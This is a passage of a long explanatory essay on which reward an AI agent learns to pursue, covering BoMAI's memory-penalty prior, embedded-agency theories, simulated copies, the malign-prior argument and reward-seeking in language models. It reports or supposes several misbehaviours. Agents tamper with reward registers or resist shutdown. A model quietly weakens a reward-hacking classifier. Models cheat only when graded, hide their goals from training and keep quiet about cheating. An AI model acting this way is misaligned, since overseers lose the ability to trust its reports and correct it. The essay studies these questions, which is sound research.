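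This reasoning assumes that BoMAI identifies reward with what the operator enters. It might instead identify reward with the value the computer stores, and then it could try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the memory cell. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, the two world-models fit the record equally well. They also concern the same room and computer, so almost all of their location bits cancel. Cohen and colleagues ask how to ensure that BoMAI favours the model in which reward is the operator's entry, and their answer does not depend on the length of the memory cell's address.

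Both of these models are signal hypotheses in a wider sense, because the operator's entry is only a report on how well BoMAI did its task. The paper accepts that BoMAI will aim to convince the operator and will be correct only as far as the operator can recognise correctness. BoMAI's prior is meant to stop it from caring about a later stage in the chain, where tampering would require action outside the room.

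The prior penalises working memory. Each world-model is a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. Between episodes the machine can use a tape of unlimited length. During an episode it has only $\ell$ cells of memory for its calculations, and its prior weight is proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell},\qquad 0<\beta<1$$

Each additional cell therefore adds a penalty of $\log_2(1/\beta)$ bits. The prior weight also depends on the particular Turing machine, but the paper leaves that part open because the safety argument does not depend on it. According to a February 2020 note on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the forum post about the algorithm, this prior replaced an earlier one and made two earlier assumptions obsolete.

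If reward is what the operator enters, a model can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and update it afterwards on the unlimited tape. If reward is the stored value after later tampering, the model has to compute what will happen outside before it outputs the reward, using only its $\ell$ cells. Suppose this takes 20 more cells. The gap is then 20 bits with $\beta=1/2$ and 200 bits with $\beta=1/1024$. The designers can make this gap as large as they like by lowering $\beta$, whereas the length of an address depends on the world and the reference machine.

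The safety theorem rests on the Space Requirements Assumption, which concerns world-models where an episode's rewards depend on effects that BoMAI's actions in that episode have outside the room. Any such model, if it is accurate enough about what happens under BoMAI's actual behaviour, is assumed to use more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually abandons such models for good approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. This is because BoMAI's most probable model becomes accurate in the long run and, with a small enough $\beta$, very probably ends up using no more memory than the true model, while an accurate model of the dangerous kind would use more. BoMAI plans with only its single most probable model, so the models it abandons do not affect its actions.

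The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at programs on the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, a public ranking of reinforcement learners, and found that among those with above-median performance, memory use increased with the size of the environment. They present this as a proof of concept. The finding makes it more plausible that larger systems take more memory to model, but it involves no comparison between a model of tampering and a model of the room.

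A severe penalty also counts against the true model, which needs memory to keep track of the operator and everything else in the room. If that takes a million cells and $\beta$ is $1/1024$, the true model starts 10 million bits behind a model that uses no memory, and BoMAI would need a great deal of data before the true model caught up. The theorem does not bound the number of episodes this takes.

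The journal version by Cohen and colleagues treats BoMAI's world-model as a black box, because it may contain nothing a person would recognise as a representation of the world. The definitions in the 2019 paper allow for this by counting a world-model as modelling a feature of the real world, such as the operator's entry, if its rewards have the same probabilities as that feature under every possible sequence of actions. Someone who knew all those probabilities could distinguish the operator's entry from the stored value without finding a separate model or bridge rule inside the program.

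## The case for a different accounting without separately priced bridge rules

Every count so far has included a world model, a bridge rule and a rule for reward. Some researchers think using this list is a mistake, because it comes from a theory in which the predictor is outside the world that it receives data from. They argue that an embedded agent needs a different theory, which may have no separate item for where the agent's signals arrive.

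### What Soares asks of a theory of induction

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) divides Solomonoff's problem into three choices: which environments a predictor might face, how to score its predictions, and how much weight to give each environment. Solomonoff chose all Turing machines, a logarithmic score and the universal prior. Soares argues that all three choices are unsettled again once the agent is part of its environment.

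Almost no Turing machines contain the agent's algorithm, so it would be strange to test the agent against all of them. The theory could use only the machines that embed the algorithm, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "embed". It is also unclear whether an agent should score better for building a new sensor or for making its surroundings easier to predict. A simplicity distribution over "possible realities" may also be hard to define.

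The disputed bits are part of how environments are weighted, but they depend on which environments are in the set. If every environment in the set embeds the agent, then the definition of "embed" has to specify where the agent's machine is in each one. That definition might replace an address without making any hypothesis longer. Until someone supplies it, we can't tell whether the 141 bits for a register should count in a correct prior.

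Soares uses a game to show that the input-output picture leaves out how an agent computes its action. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or crack the box and take all ten, which requires a very large amount of computation. A thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The result therefore depends on how the agent computes its action as well as on the action itself. AIXI's environments receive only the action, so none of them can represent this game.

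A theory for embedded agents must also score what happens in the world, because an agent that maximises observed reward will tend to take over its input channel. Soares calls the resulting problem ontology identification. Suppose the goal is to create diamond, which the designers define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. To score a world, the theory has to find the atoms inside an arbitrary program that simulates it, and that program may use quantum fields instead of atoms. The diamond goal needs no address, but it needs a translation for every kind of physics the agent might come to believe in. The earlier estimate of 50 bits for the goal of reducing suffering assumed that the world model already included this translation.

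Soares states these requirements without claiming to meet them. He gives a reason to distrust the existing counts but does not say which hypothesis a better count would favour.

### Whether an agent can do without bridge hypotheses

A physical agent that fully understood itself might seem not to need a bridge rule, since its perceptions would be physical events like any others. Bensinger (2014), in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, takes this idea seriously because the complexity of bridge hypotheses is hard to measure and they may fail after the agent is upgraded.

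Bensinger nevertheless doubts that an agent can do without bridge rules. Learning requires one process that delivers new information and another that the information changes. Cai, the colour-predicting agent, would see colours but expect nothing if it lacked the second process, and its beliefs would never change if it lacked the first. If it had both processes but no link between them, it would collect data and never use it. Bensinger concedes that some single process might replace both, but he does not know what it would look like. His argument shows that an agent needs some link between data and beliefs, but not that the link must be a separate part of each hypothesis, with its own length.

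The commenter Squark described a formalism without separate bridge rules. The agent starts with an innate model of reality that already contains bridging rules, and every later hypothesis maps onto that model. The mapping still has to connect new physics to the old model, so its length may replace that of the bridge rule. Another commenter asked whether the agent's location is part of the bridge hypothesis or needs no further specification. Bensinger answered that indexical knowledge did not yet seem to be a solved problem.

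### The exchange over updateless decision theory

The one candidate that Bensinger knew of was updateless decision theory (UDT), which Jim Babcock, Vladimir Slepnev and Wei Dai had raised in discussion. An ordinary agent revises its beliefs after each observation and then picks an action. An updateless agent keeps its original beliefs and picks a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to every sequence of inputs it might receive. With a simplicity prior over universes $u$, it looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

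$$\sum_u 2^{-K(u)}\,V(u,\pi)$$

where $V(u,\pi)$ is how well universe $u$ turns out if the agent's program follows $\pi$. The formula charges for the length of the universe and for nothing else. Since the agent never compares a hypothesis with its data, defenders of UDT saw no need for a hypothesis that links the two.

Sceptics replied that the link is still there. A policy maps sensory sequences to actions, so someone has already decided what counts as a sensory sequence. One defender offered a version that chooses among programs for an abstract robot, but the robot also has input channels. Another objection was that the choice of input encoding should add no complexity, because if one sensor writes 1 for red and another writes 0, a policy for the first ought to determine the policy for the second. The sceptics accepted this in principle, but pointed out that it relies on a mathematical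 reasoner that can recognise the two policies as equivalent, which nobody has built.

The sceptics also asked how the agent would identify which processes in a universe carry out its computation. To evaluate $V(u,\pi)$, it has to know what in $u$ depends on its program. The formula assigns no bits to this information, so the task of locating the agent has moved from the prior to the mathematical reasoning that evaluates $V$. The sceptics still granted that UDT may partly explain how to write bridging laws. Bensinger said he did not understand UDT well enough to judge.

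### Physics and the outputs of programs

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* makes the question "where is my program?" part of a formal theory. Each of Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses is about both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. For example, one hypothesis might be that a calculator will display 63 if the program for 7 × 9 outputs 63, and 42 if it outputs 42. An agent with limited computing power doesn't know what every program outputs, so it can be uncertain about mathematics as well as physics.

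An operation called the bridge transform then works out which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical state would reveal the program's output. Suppose that a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a certain program outputs 0, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 1, and that the agent has no idea which output is correct. The two predictions overlap by 0.3 for "on" and by 0.1 for "off". The transform allows a probability of at most 0.4 that the universe does not run the program:

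$$1-d_{TV}=1-0.6=0.4$$

Here $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. If the lamp behaved the same way for both outputs, the limit would be 1. If the output fixed the lamp's state, the limit would be 0, and the universe would certainly run the program.

Kosoy says the transform breaks down for ordinary probabilities because it then implies that more or less every program is always running. The transform tests whether a program is idle by changing its output everywhere while leaving the physical world alone, then checking whether the result still fits the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent gives outputs 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. Changing every 1 to a 0 gives output 0 a probability of 1, which contradicts those beliefs. The program therefore counts as running even if nothing in the world depends on it.

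The theory avoids this by using a set of distributions. If the set includes "certainly 0", "certainly 1" and everything in between, the changed belief is still in the set, and the program can count as idle. Economists call uncertainty without a definite probability Knightian. An infra-Bayesian agent evaluates each policy by its worst expected result across the distributions in its set.

Kosoy and Appel invented these sets for infra-Bayesianism rather than for the bridge transform. Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that they developed infra-Bayesianism to analyse learning when the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. An embedded agent is always in this position because it is smaller than its world.

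### A signal without a register

The agent locates itself by working out which inputs the universe runs its source code on. A history of observations and actions counts as real if the universe has run the agent's program at every earlier step. This condition separates the theory from the simplest form of UDT, which also makes the agent responsible for copies with fake memories. Kosoy and Appel object that an agent cannot learn unless it can trust its memory. They call their definition tentative because only one result supports it so far.

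Value attaches to computations as well. Kosoy and Appel considered attaching it to physical states, but each hypothesis may describe those states differently, so each would need another bridge rule to map its physics to the things the agent values. They instead define a loss, a number the agent tries to keep low, over facts about which programs run and what they output. A diamond maximiser's loss would concern simulations of the physics that defines diamond. A selfish agent's loss would concern its own program and the histories on which the universe runs it.

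A selfish agent that wants its reward input to be 1 has the goal that the universe run its program on a history containing that 1. Putting a card in front of the camera would achieve this. The goal can be stated without naming a planet or memory address. It also doesn't have to include the agent's source code, because the agent can obtain that by quining, a technique that lets a program refer to its own text. The reference to that code is part of the loss function, so it doesn't lengthen any hypothesis about the world.

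The agent still has to work out that a universe with this physics, this camera and this card would run its program on the desired history. In the theory, this knowledge consists of logical connections between the program that computes the physics and the agent's program. Specifying location therefore takes less description length but more mathematical reasoning, as in UDT, and there is no theorem on how much reasoning is enough.

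The new accounting also changes how many bits it takes to specify the world-state hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel object that a Cartesian agent treats whatever is simple to observe as simple in the world. "All the pixels are black" is a short condition on the agent's input, so the hypothesis that physics will change when the camera goes dark needs few extra bits, even though throwing a towel over a camera should not affect physics. A physicalist hypothesis has to state the condition in terms of matter and light, which makes the exception long to describe.

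The same reasoning applies to the magic box. Someone who claims the reward will keep matching the box while a card covers the lens is proposing an exception to the physics of light and cables. A physicalist agent should therefore expect the card to change its reward, though the location-cost argument implies the opposite.

Whether the agent would use the card depends on its loss function. A loss about suffering could be defined over the computations that make up suffering, wherever they run, and the card would not reduce that loss. A loss about one particular box would still need a way to identify that box. The theory takes the loss function as given, whereas Cohen's agent has to infer its goal from past rewards. A physicalist agent that also had to infer its goal would need a prior over loss functions, and a bit gap could reappear in that prior.

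### The monotonicity principle

In its original form, the bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal some small detail that depends on the program. This restricts the agent's preferences so that the loss must not rise if the universe runs more programs and their outputs stay the same. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

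Kosoy illustrates it with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Write $L$ for the loss. The principle requires

$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{red})\ge L(\text{both})$$

and the same with green in place of red. Losses of 10 for neither, 7 for red, 5 for green and 4 for both would be allowed. An agent that found the red room worse than no experience at all would not be.

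For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome, so the agent has a reason to resist being shut down. Another copy of the agent can never make things worse. In Kosoy and Appel's main construction, the loss depends only on the best-off copy, so an agent that cares about its reward input could achieve a low loss by running one copy of its program on a history full of high rewards, without touching the original register.

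The obvious objection is that people can imagine lives worse than death and worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offer four replies, roughly in order of plausibility:

1. People are not perfect physicalists, so their preferences need not obey the principle.
2. Something is wrong with the formalism.
3. No agent can be certain that death is the end, so a preference for death may reflect hopes about what follows.
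4. The principle is correct, and we should accept its odd consequences.

The third reply seems to me a weak account of human preferences, since someone can prefer death to torture while expecting nothing afterwards. In a later comment, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

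*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, removes the restriction. Its "conservative" bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which physics reveals as little as the hypothesis allows. A hypothesis can now rule out the universe running a program, so an agent can prefer that the program not run. A selfish agent with several copies can also care about all of them.

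Under the original transform, learning more never adds possibilities to the result, but the new transform loses this guarantee. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a counterexample with a single physical state and a program that outputs 1 or 2. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the universe does not run the program. If it then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the universe does run it. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair and expected it to interfere with learning.

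Kosoy and Appel had not proved that their agents learn faster than Cartesian ones, and the 2025 revision still lists a learning theory as the framework's most important missing piece. It adds that formal guarantees will need assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory. That assumption is awkward for an agent that might overwrite the memory register holding its reward. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the framework to physics, calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

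### Rewards that an experiment can reveal

Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* proposes a less radical change, keeping the Cartesian division between agent and environment but dropping the assumption that the agent perceives its reward. Someone in Dominica who donates to prevent malaria in Africa cares about the result even though she may never see it. Similarly, an agent could have a reward that it can only estimate, perhaps with some effort.

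The simplest way to allow this is to give every hidden state of the world a reward. But suppose one hypothesis rewards only action A, another rewards only action B, and both predict the same observations. The agent can never find out which is true. If they are equally probable, every policy earns on average half of what an informed agent would. Kosoy concludes that reward should not depend on mere labels in a model.

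Kosoy therefore defines a state by its observable consequences. An instrumental state specifies how probable each sequence of observations is under every policy the agent might follow, so two situations with the same probabilities are the same state. An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each state, varies continuously, and gives a mixture of states the weighted average of their rewards. She proves that for every such function there is an experiment that is certain to end and whose average result equals the reward of the state in which it began.

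This definition can distinguish the box from the camera. With a card in front of the lens, the camera records 1 whether the box shows 0.43 or 0.90. These are still different states, because the agent would see different numbers if it removed the card. A reward function can give them different values, and an agent with that function gains nothing by holding up the card.

Kosoy suggests measuring the simplicity of a reward function by the length of a program that carries out an experiment and scores its result, though she leaves the details to future work. The experiment then replaces the address. For the signal hypothesis, the experiment is just to read the reward input. For the number on the box, it also has to find the box and clear the view. If, to use invented numbers, reading the input takes 10 bits and the other steps take 40 more, the prior favours the signal by about a trillion to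 1. More generally, a world-state goal is likely to need a longer program if its experiment includes the signal's experiment as a step. The complexity is now in the instructions for checking, and most of it belongs to the world-state hypothesis.

Kosoy also proves a bound on regret, which is the reward an agent loses by not knowing the environment from the start. The bound covers agents that can see the full state of their environment but don't know what it is worth, such as a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. It assumes that every mistake can be reversed. Destroying the reward equipment or the agent would usually break this assumption.

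Death is a particular difficulty for instrumental reward functions. If the agent receives one special observation forever after it dies, all deaths are the same state and have the same reward, so a bodyguard robot could not prefer a death that saves its client to one that doesn't. Likewise, if someone permanently sealed the box behind the card so that no experiment could reveal its number, 0.43 and 0.90 would become the same state, and no instrumental reward function could make the agent care which one the box showed.

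## Which register is meant: copies, simulations and evidence from language models

In the counts so far, "the register" has named one definite thing, but the phrase has at least three readings. It could mean this physical cell at a certain address in a certain machine, whatever cell feeds this running program on any machine, or any cell of this kind anywhere. While the agent's program stays on one machine, and no other machine has a cell like its own, all three readings fit every past reward equally well. If someone moves the program to another machine, the readings no longer all refer to the same cell.

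### A program that changes machines

Suppose the program runs on machine A. On Friday its engineers will copy it to machine B, memory included, and then switch A off. The agent learns of the plan on Thursday, while it can still act. For the third reading, let "a cell of this kind" be any memory cell set aside to hold a reward, and suppose that A has the only one until Friday. If there are several later, the third reading needs a rule for combining them, which here is to take the highest value. (The sum or the average would fit the past just as well, since with one cell all these rules give the same number.)

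The table shows the reward each reading predicts for Saturday. B's cell will hold 0.43 unless the agent interferes, and a cell without power counts as 0.

| What the agent arranges | This cell | The cell that feeds this program | Any such cell |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing; the move goes ahead | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| A keeps its power, with a 1 in its old cell | 1 | 0.43 | 1 |
| B's cell holds a 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
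| A new reward cell on a spare machine holds a 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 1 |

An agent that accepts the first reading has a reason to stop the engineers from cutting A's power, even though its program will have left A. An agent that accepts the second would let the move go ahead and then try to control B's cell. On the third reading, three of the four options earn the same reward, so the agent would pick the easiest of them, which might be to rent another computer and leave A and B alone.

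The readings also differ in length. The first, which gives the cell's coordinates, takes 141 bits by the earlier count. The third takes 52 bits, of which 50 name about three concepts, such as "cell", "hold" and "reward", and 2 choose one of four combining rules. The second takes 67 bits, made up of the same 50 plus 17 for a concept such as "continuation", which is needed to track the program to B and exclude other programs with reward cells. The third reading, "any such cell", is 15 bits shorter than the second, "the cell that feeds this program", so on these invented figures it starts out 32,768 times as probable.

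The order changes if the agent already has a bridge rule that follows its program from machine to machine. Picking the reward field out of 32 then takes 5 bits, which is all the second reading requires. The first reading can add a time to those 5 bits, as in "the cell that fed this program at noon on Thursday". Choosing one second in a year takes 25 bits, so the first reading takes 30 in total. The third reading still takes up to 52.

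A bridge rule that locates the memory block by coordinates would instead predict that the camera's images stop on Friday along with the rewards. A world-state hypothesis that uses the same bridge rule to predict the images therefore has the same ambiguity as the signal hypothesis.

The 141 bits in the location-cost argument thus apply to only one reading, counted from the outside. The universal prior gives most weight to the shortest version of a hypothesis, and the goal of reducing suffering, at 50 bits, is only 2 bits shorter than "any such cell", so the prior favors it by 4 to 1. Guarding the original register would also do little against the "any such cell" version, because any other reward cell would serve the agent just as well.

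### Two copies that cannot tell which they are

If the engineers leave A running for an hour after the copy, two identical programs with identical memories are running at once. "This running program" could then refer to either one. Like Lewis's two gods, neither program can tell which one it is from its memories.

*Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) proposes a rule for such cases. The paper is about cosmology, where a theory may predict a universe so large that it contains many observers who could be us. Such a theory gives probabilities for the state of the universe, which the paper calls third-person probabilities. To test the theory, we need probabilities for what we ourselves will observe, called first-person probabilities.

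The basic unit is the observer-instant, an observer at one moment. An observer is any physical entity that can record and use information, so a program with a memory would qualify. Its subjective state is everything it believes at that moment about itself and its surroundings, true or false. Under the Principle of Self-Locating Indifference, an observer should predict its future as if it had been picked at random, with equal chances, from all the observer-instants that the theory predicts and that share its subjective state.

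With two machines, the indifference rule gives each copy a probability of one half of being on A, the machine about to lose power. With 999 copies elsewhere, the probability would be 1 in 1,000, which corresponds to about 10 bits and agrees with the $\log_2 N$ rule for finding one of $N$ observers. Unlike UDASSA, it gives every copy the same weight, regardless of the length of the copy's address.

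The copies share a subjective state only while their beliefs match. If the copy on B reads "B" on a label, the two are no longer in the same group, and each can work out where it is without the rule.

The argument for the rule is that it maximises the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly, provided the theory is true. If each of 1,000 copies bets that it is not on A, 999 of them win. Opponents treat the assumption that we are typical as one option among many. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki used a parable about humans and Jovians, who live on Jupiter, to argue that this assumption can lead to absurd conclusions. Azhar and colleagues dispute this, and their narrow choice of group supports their case because a human and a Jovian are very unlikely to share all their beliefs. They set aside the problem of defining equal chances in an infinite universe, where UDASSA's unequal weights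 have an advantage.

A theory usually allows several possible universes, each with its own probability. Azhar and colleagues also weight each universe by the number of observer-instants it contains in the relevant subjective state. Suppose a theory gives equal probability to a universe with one copy of the agent and a universe with 1,000. Under their proposal, the agent should favour the second by 1,000 to 1. UDASSA would leave the odds even, because each of the 1,000 copies gets a thousandth of their universe's weight.

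They mention an example from earlier work by Garriga and Vilenkin that makes the weighting easier to accept. In it, half of all civilisations are large and half are small, each has exactly one astronomer, and nobody knows the size of their own civilisation. An astronomer should give even odds to living in a large civilisation, since half of astronomers do. An ordinary citizen should think a large one more likely, because most citizens live in one.

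The rule has two consequences for a reward learner. First, a hypothesis about one particular copy's register needs extra information to pick out that copy, while "the register that feeds me" does not, because the rule averages over the places where "me" might be. Second, a universe with many simulated copies can dominate the agent's beliefs even if the theory assigns it a low probability. Suppose the theory assigns a probability of one in a million to a universe with a billion simulated copies of the agent, and otherwise predicts a single real one. Weighting by the number of copies makes the odds about 1,000 to 1 that the agent is simulated and that its reward comes from a register in the simulators' computer. This result holds only if the simulated copies have exactly the agent's beliefs.

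### A cheap place in another universe

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had also written about simulated agents in 2016, but his argument was based on description length. In it, the simulators matter mainly because they can write to a place that a short program can find, and less because of how many copies they run.

The argument starts from the premise that a universe can be described in very few bits. Christiano thinks Turing machines with only two to four internal states can probably produce universes rich enough for life. A machine with four states and two symbols has a table of eight instructions. Each instruction specifies one of two symbols to write, one of two directions to move and one of four next states. That gives 16 options, or 4 bits, per instruction, so the whole table takes 32 bits.

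*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that a program must then specify where in the universe to read its output. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, the program might sample one cell at regular intervals. It might instead check whether a certain pattern appears in a certain region, or whether the number of cells that are on is odd or even. Some of these choices take very few bits to specify.

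Suppose that intelligent life evolves in such a universe and wants to influence other universes. It could work out which places a short program would likely read and build machinery to control what appears there. Whatever it writes there gets a good deal of weight under the universal prior, because a short program prints it. It could write the exact sequence of inputs that an agent in our universe has received.

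*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes how the simulators might choose their targets. They would sample civilisations and find the inputs to which those civilisations apply Solomonoff induction. They would then favour each sequence according to the prior probability of their own universe, under the version of the prior that the target civilisation uses, and how much they would gain by corrupting the predictions. They would copy the inputs faithfully until a prediction mattered, and then write whatever suited them.

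For a reward learner, this adds a fourth candidate for the register, an easily specified cell in the simulators' universe. It fits every past reward as well as the real register does. An agent that believed this candidate was correct would do whatever it expected the simulators to reward.

An example with invented numbers shows why the simulators' cell might take fewer bits to specify than the real register. Suppose the simulators' universe takes 32 bits and the place to read takes 8. Assume also that the simulators sample universes like ours in proportion to each universe's prior weight, so that our laws of physics take about as many bits by this route as by the direct one and drop out of the comparison. If the simulators imitate one of a million important predictors in our universe, picking out this agent takes another 20 bits. The total is 60 bits, against 141 for the real register's coordinates.

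The simulators would imitate the camera's images of the box along with the rewards, so their sequence competes with both hypotheses, and the argument does not favour the signal hypothesis over the world-state hypothesis. But the argument relies on the central premise of the location-cost argument, that a hypothesis about the agent's real sensors needs bits to specify their address. If it needed none, the simulators could not save bits by using a place with a shorter address.

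The most direct objection is that an honest hypothesis can take the same short cut. The simulators save bits by concentrating on predictions that matter. A program could instead simulate our universe, search it for data that people use in important predictions, and print one of those streams, with no simulators involved. One participant in a later exchange guessed at the lengths, before choosing a particular stream:

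| Step | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simulators emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The machine has not begun its output before they take control | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly which output they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important predictors | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive later | 5 | 1–12 |
| All of the above | 96 | 47–277 |
| An honest program that searches for important predictions | 30 | 18–100 |

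On the participant's best guesses, the honest program is 66 bits shorter, which gives odds of about $7\times10^{19}$ to 1 against the simulators. But the ranges overlap, so the same figures also allow the simulators' program to be shorter. Defenders of Christiano's argument doubt that "find an important prediction" is a short instruction. They think a program could more easily look for something cruder, such as the sequence that appears most often, and the simulators could make sure that sequence is theirs.

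The largest item in the table reflects a second objection, that the simulators do not know which place in their universe a program reads. If they know nothing about this, they can only guess according to the prior, and any camera they choose has no special chance of being connected to the output. The reply is that their best guess only needs to be likelier than one particular camera on Earth, which is a modest requirement.

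Controlling the place where the output is read may be harder than guessing it. In a universe with a centre that its inhabitants can reach, they could leave a message there. But in most simple universes that produce life, the most natural place to read may be out of reach. For example, if the output is whether the number of live cells is odd or even, a single change anywhere in the grid reverses it, so the simulators would have to keep track of the whole grid.

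The simulators' motive is also uncertain, since they would use enormous computation to gain a small influence over someone else's beliefs. A real agent would also have trouble entertaining the hypothesis. The universal prior ignores running time, but a physical agent would have to compute a universe for long enough for life to evolve there and simulate ours. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* now presents some support for the argument, based on what it describes as a mistake in the universal distribution, but still expresses many reservations.

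The objections weaken the case for simulators more than they weaken the point about addresses. The universal prior gives more weight to shorter descriptions that produce the right data, and a description of the physical path by which the data reached the agent may be longer than another that produces the same data. A designer therefore cannot assume that the shortest signal hypothesis refers to the register that the engineers installed.

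### Rewards for an action, an episode or a family of models

Language models give some evidence about which reading training favours in practice. The evidence consists of behaviour and written reasoning, neither of which shows how many bits it takes to describe any of the readings.

Alex Meinke, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, lists several concepts of reward that a model might have, including what the grader (whatever scores the model's work) wants, what will update the model's weights, and the number in a particular memory location. He calls a model a "reward-seeker" if it thinks about the grading process and optimises for it, and leaves open which of these concepts the model uses.

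Researchers more often ask how much of the reward a model pursues. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines a reward-on-the-episode seeker as a model that chooses actions leading to higher reward on the current training episode. An episode is the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, and it need not be a single conversation. If a model does a task and then receives a separate reward for confessing whether it cheated, the confession belongs to another episode.

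A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about what reinforces its current action. In basic reinforcement learning, that is the return at time $t$,

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Take three actions with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and no discount, so $\gamma=1$. Their returns are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, because each action counts only the rewards from then on. If the whole reward of 1 arrives at the end instead, as is standard for language models, all three returns are 1. The two kinds of model then behave identically, and training cannot distinguish between them.

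A model could also care about more than the episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* describes one that maximises reward for a larger self, such as all models with the same weights. All three definitions are versions of "whatever feeds this running program", but they differ in whether "this" covers an action, an episode or a whole family of running copies.

### The reward-hacking study and Meinke's reading

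The most relevant behaviour comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of misalignment that arises from reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The researchers trained a model in environments taken from real model development. When asked to write a prompt for a classifier that would detect reward hacking, the model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier without making this obvious. A weaker classifier could not help the model on that episode, because nobody was going to apply the classifier there.

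Meinke treats this as mild evidence that the model valued reward at least partly non-indexically. On his reading, it sabotaged the research so that future instances of itself could easily get reward. An agent that cared only about its present register would have had no reason to do that.

This evidence counts against "this cell" more clearly than it supports "any such cell". Future instances of *itself* are still a particular group of programs, so a broad version of the second reading may fit the model. Support for the third reading would require the model to go to similar trouble for the rewards of unrelated models. The sabotage might also have come from a general habit of undermining oversight, rather than from concern for anyone's future reward. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* calls the evidence weak because the researchers built this model specifically to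 exhibit reward hacking.

A later Anthropic study by Qi and colleagues points towards a narrower concern, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. In August 2026 they reported on a version of Claude they had trained on the worst environments they could find. It cheated on many benchmarks, but it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example, but the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. We might expect a model that cared about the rewards of all its instances to protect those rewards even when nobody was grading it. But a learned habit of behaving differently on graded tasks would also explain these results, without any concern for reward.

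Commenters also disagree about what everyday use shows. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one argues that a model that always sought reward on the episode would be far less useful and would waste huge amounts of time on strategies that only work in training. Another replies that this relies too much on one person's experience, and that other users report more misbehaviour.

### How training might widen or narrow the self

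Meinke was answering a post that gave two reasons to expect an indexical goal. The first was that training selects among personas a model has already learned from text. Anthropic explains that a model could have learned them because modelling the kind of agent who would write a passage helps to predict it. Meinke thinks the same reasoning could favour goals about something in the real world over goals that concern only the current run.

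Text about AI may also encourage a broad idea of the self, because writers usually use one name for all the running copies of a model. Developers reinforce this when they train a consistent character. But an AI has several coherent ways to define itself. *The Artificial Self* lists the instance, the model and the persona among them, and reports that different models tend towards different ones.

The second reason was that training several agents together forces each to care about its own reward. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* works through some cases. Suppose a model cheats on a task, and developers then reward it in a separate episode for confessing honestly. A model that cares about all its instances may keep quiet so that the developers don't fix the flaw it exploited, and so lose the reward for confessing. If several instances work on one piece of software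 and each is rewarded for its own part, an instance that stops to help another loses reward. An instance also loses reward if it spends its time changing the training environment for later episodes. In each case, training reinforces attention to the present episode.

Meinke finds this plausible but thinks another kind of training has the opposite effect. A model on a long task may hand parts of it to other instances, or continue from a summary after its working context fills up, and it does better if it treats those instances as itself. He expects current training to involve substantially more of this than competition between agents. The opposing post agrees that competition is not yet part of the usual training on automatically graded tasks, but predicts that it will become more common.

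A model with a broad goal might also keep that goal through training by hiding it, acting as though only the present episode mattered so that training would not correct the goal. To do this, the model must reason about how training will alter it. Zvi's *Misaligned!* quotes an Apollo Research report that in about one or two runs per thousand, GLM-5.3 considered how its current actions might become training data and affect its future self. That is some evidence that a model can represent a self beyond the episode, but not that it seeks reward for that self.

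*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* gives a 55 per cent probability that near-future reward-seekers will care only about the episode, 25 per cent that they will care about more and protect that goal, and 20 per cent that they will care about more but not protect it. These are one author's tentative judgements. One reason for the first figure is that the two goals share most of their structure. A small change to the model's weights might turn one into the other by altering what the model counts as itself.

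### Measuring sensitivity to a grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, have a more controlled way to test whether a model follows reward at all. They train two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite contents. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while another authority, such as the developer, prefers ordinary loops. In the other set the preferences are the other way round. The "grader gap" is the difference between the two copies in how often they write comprehensions:

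$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}(\text{grader favours them})-\text{rate}(\text{grader opposes them})$$

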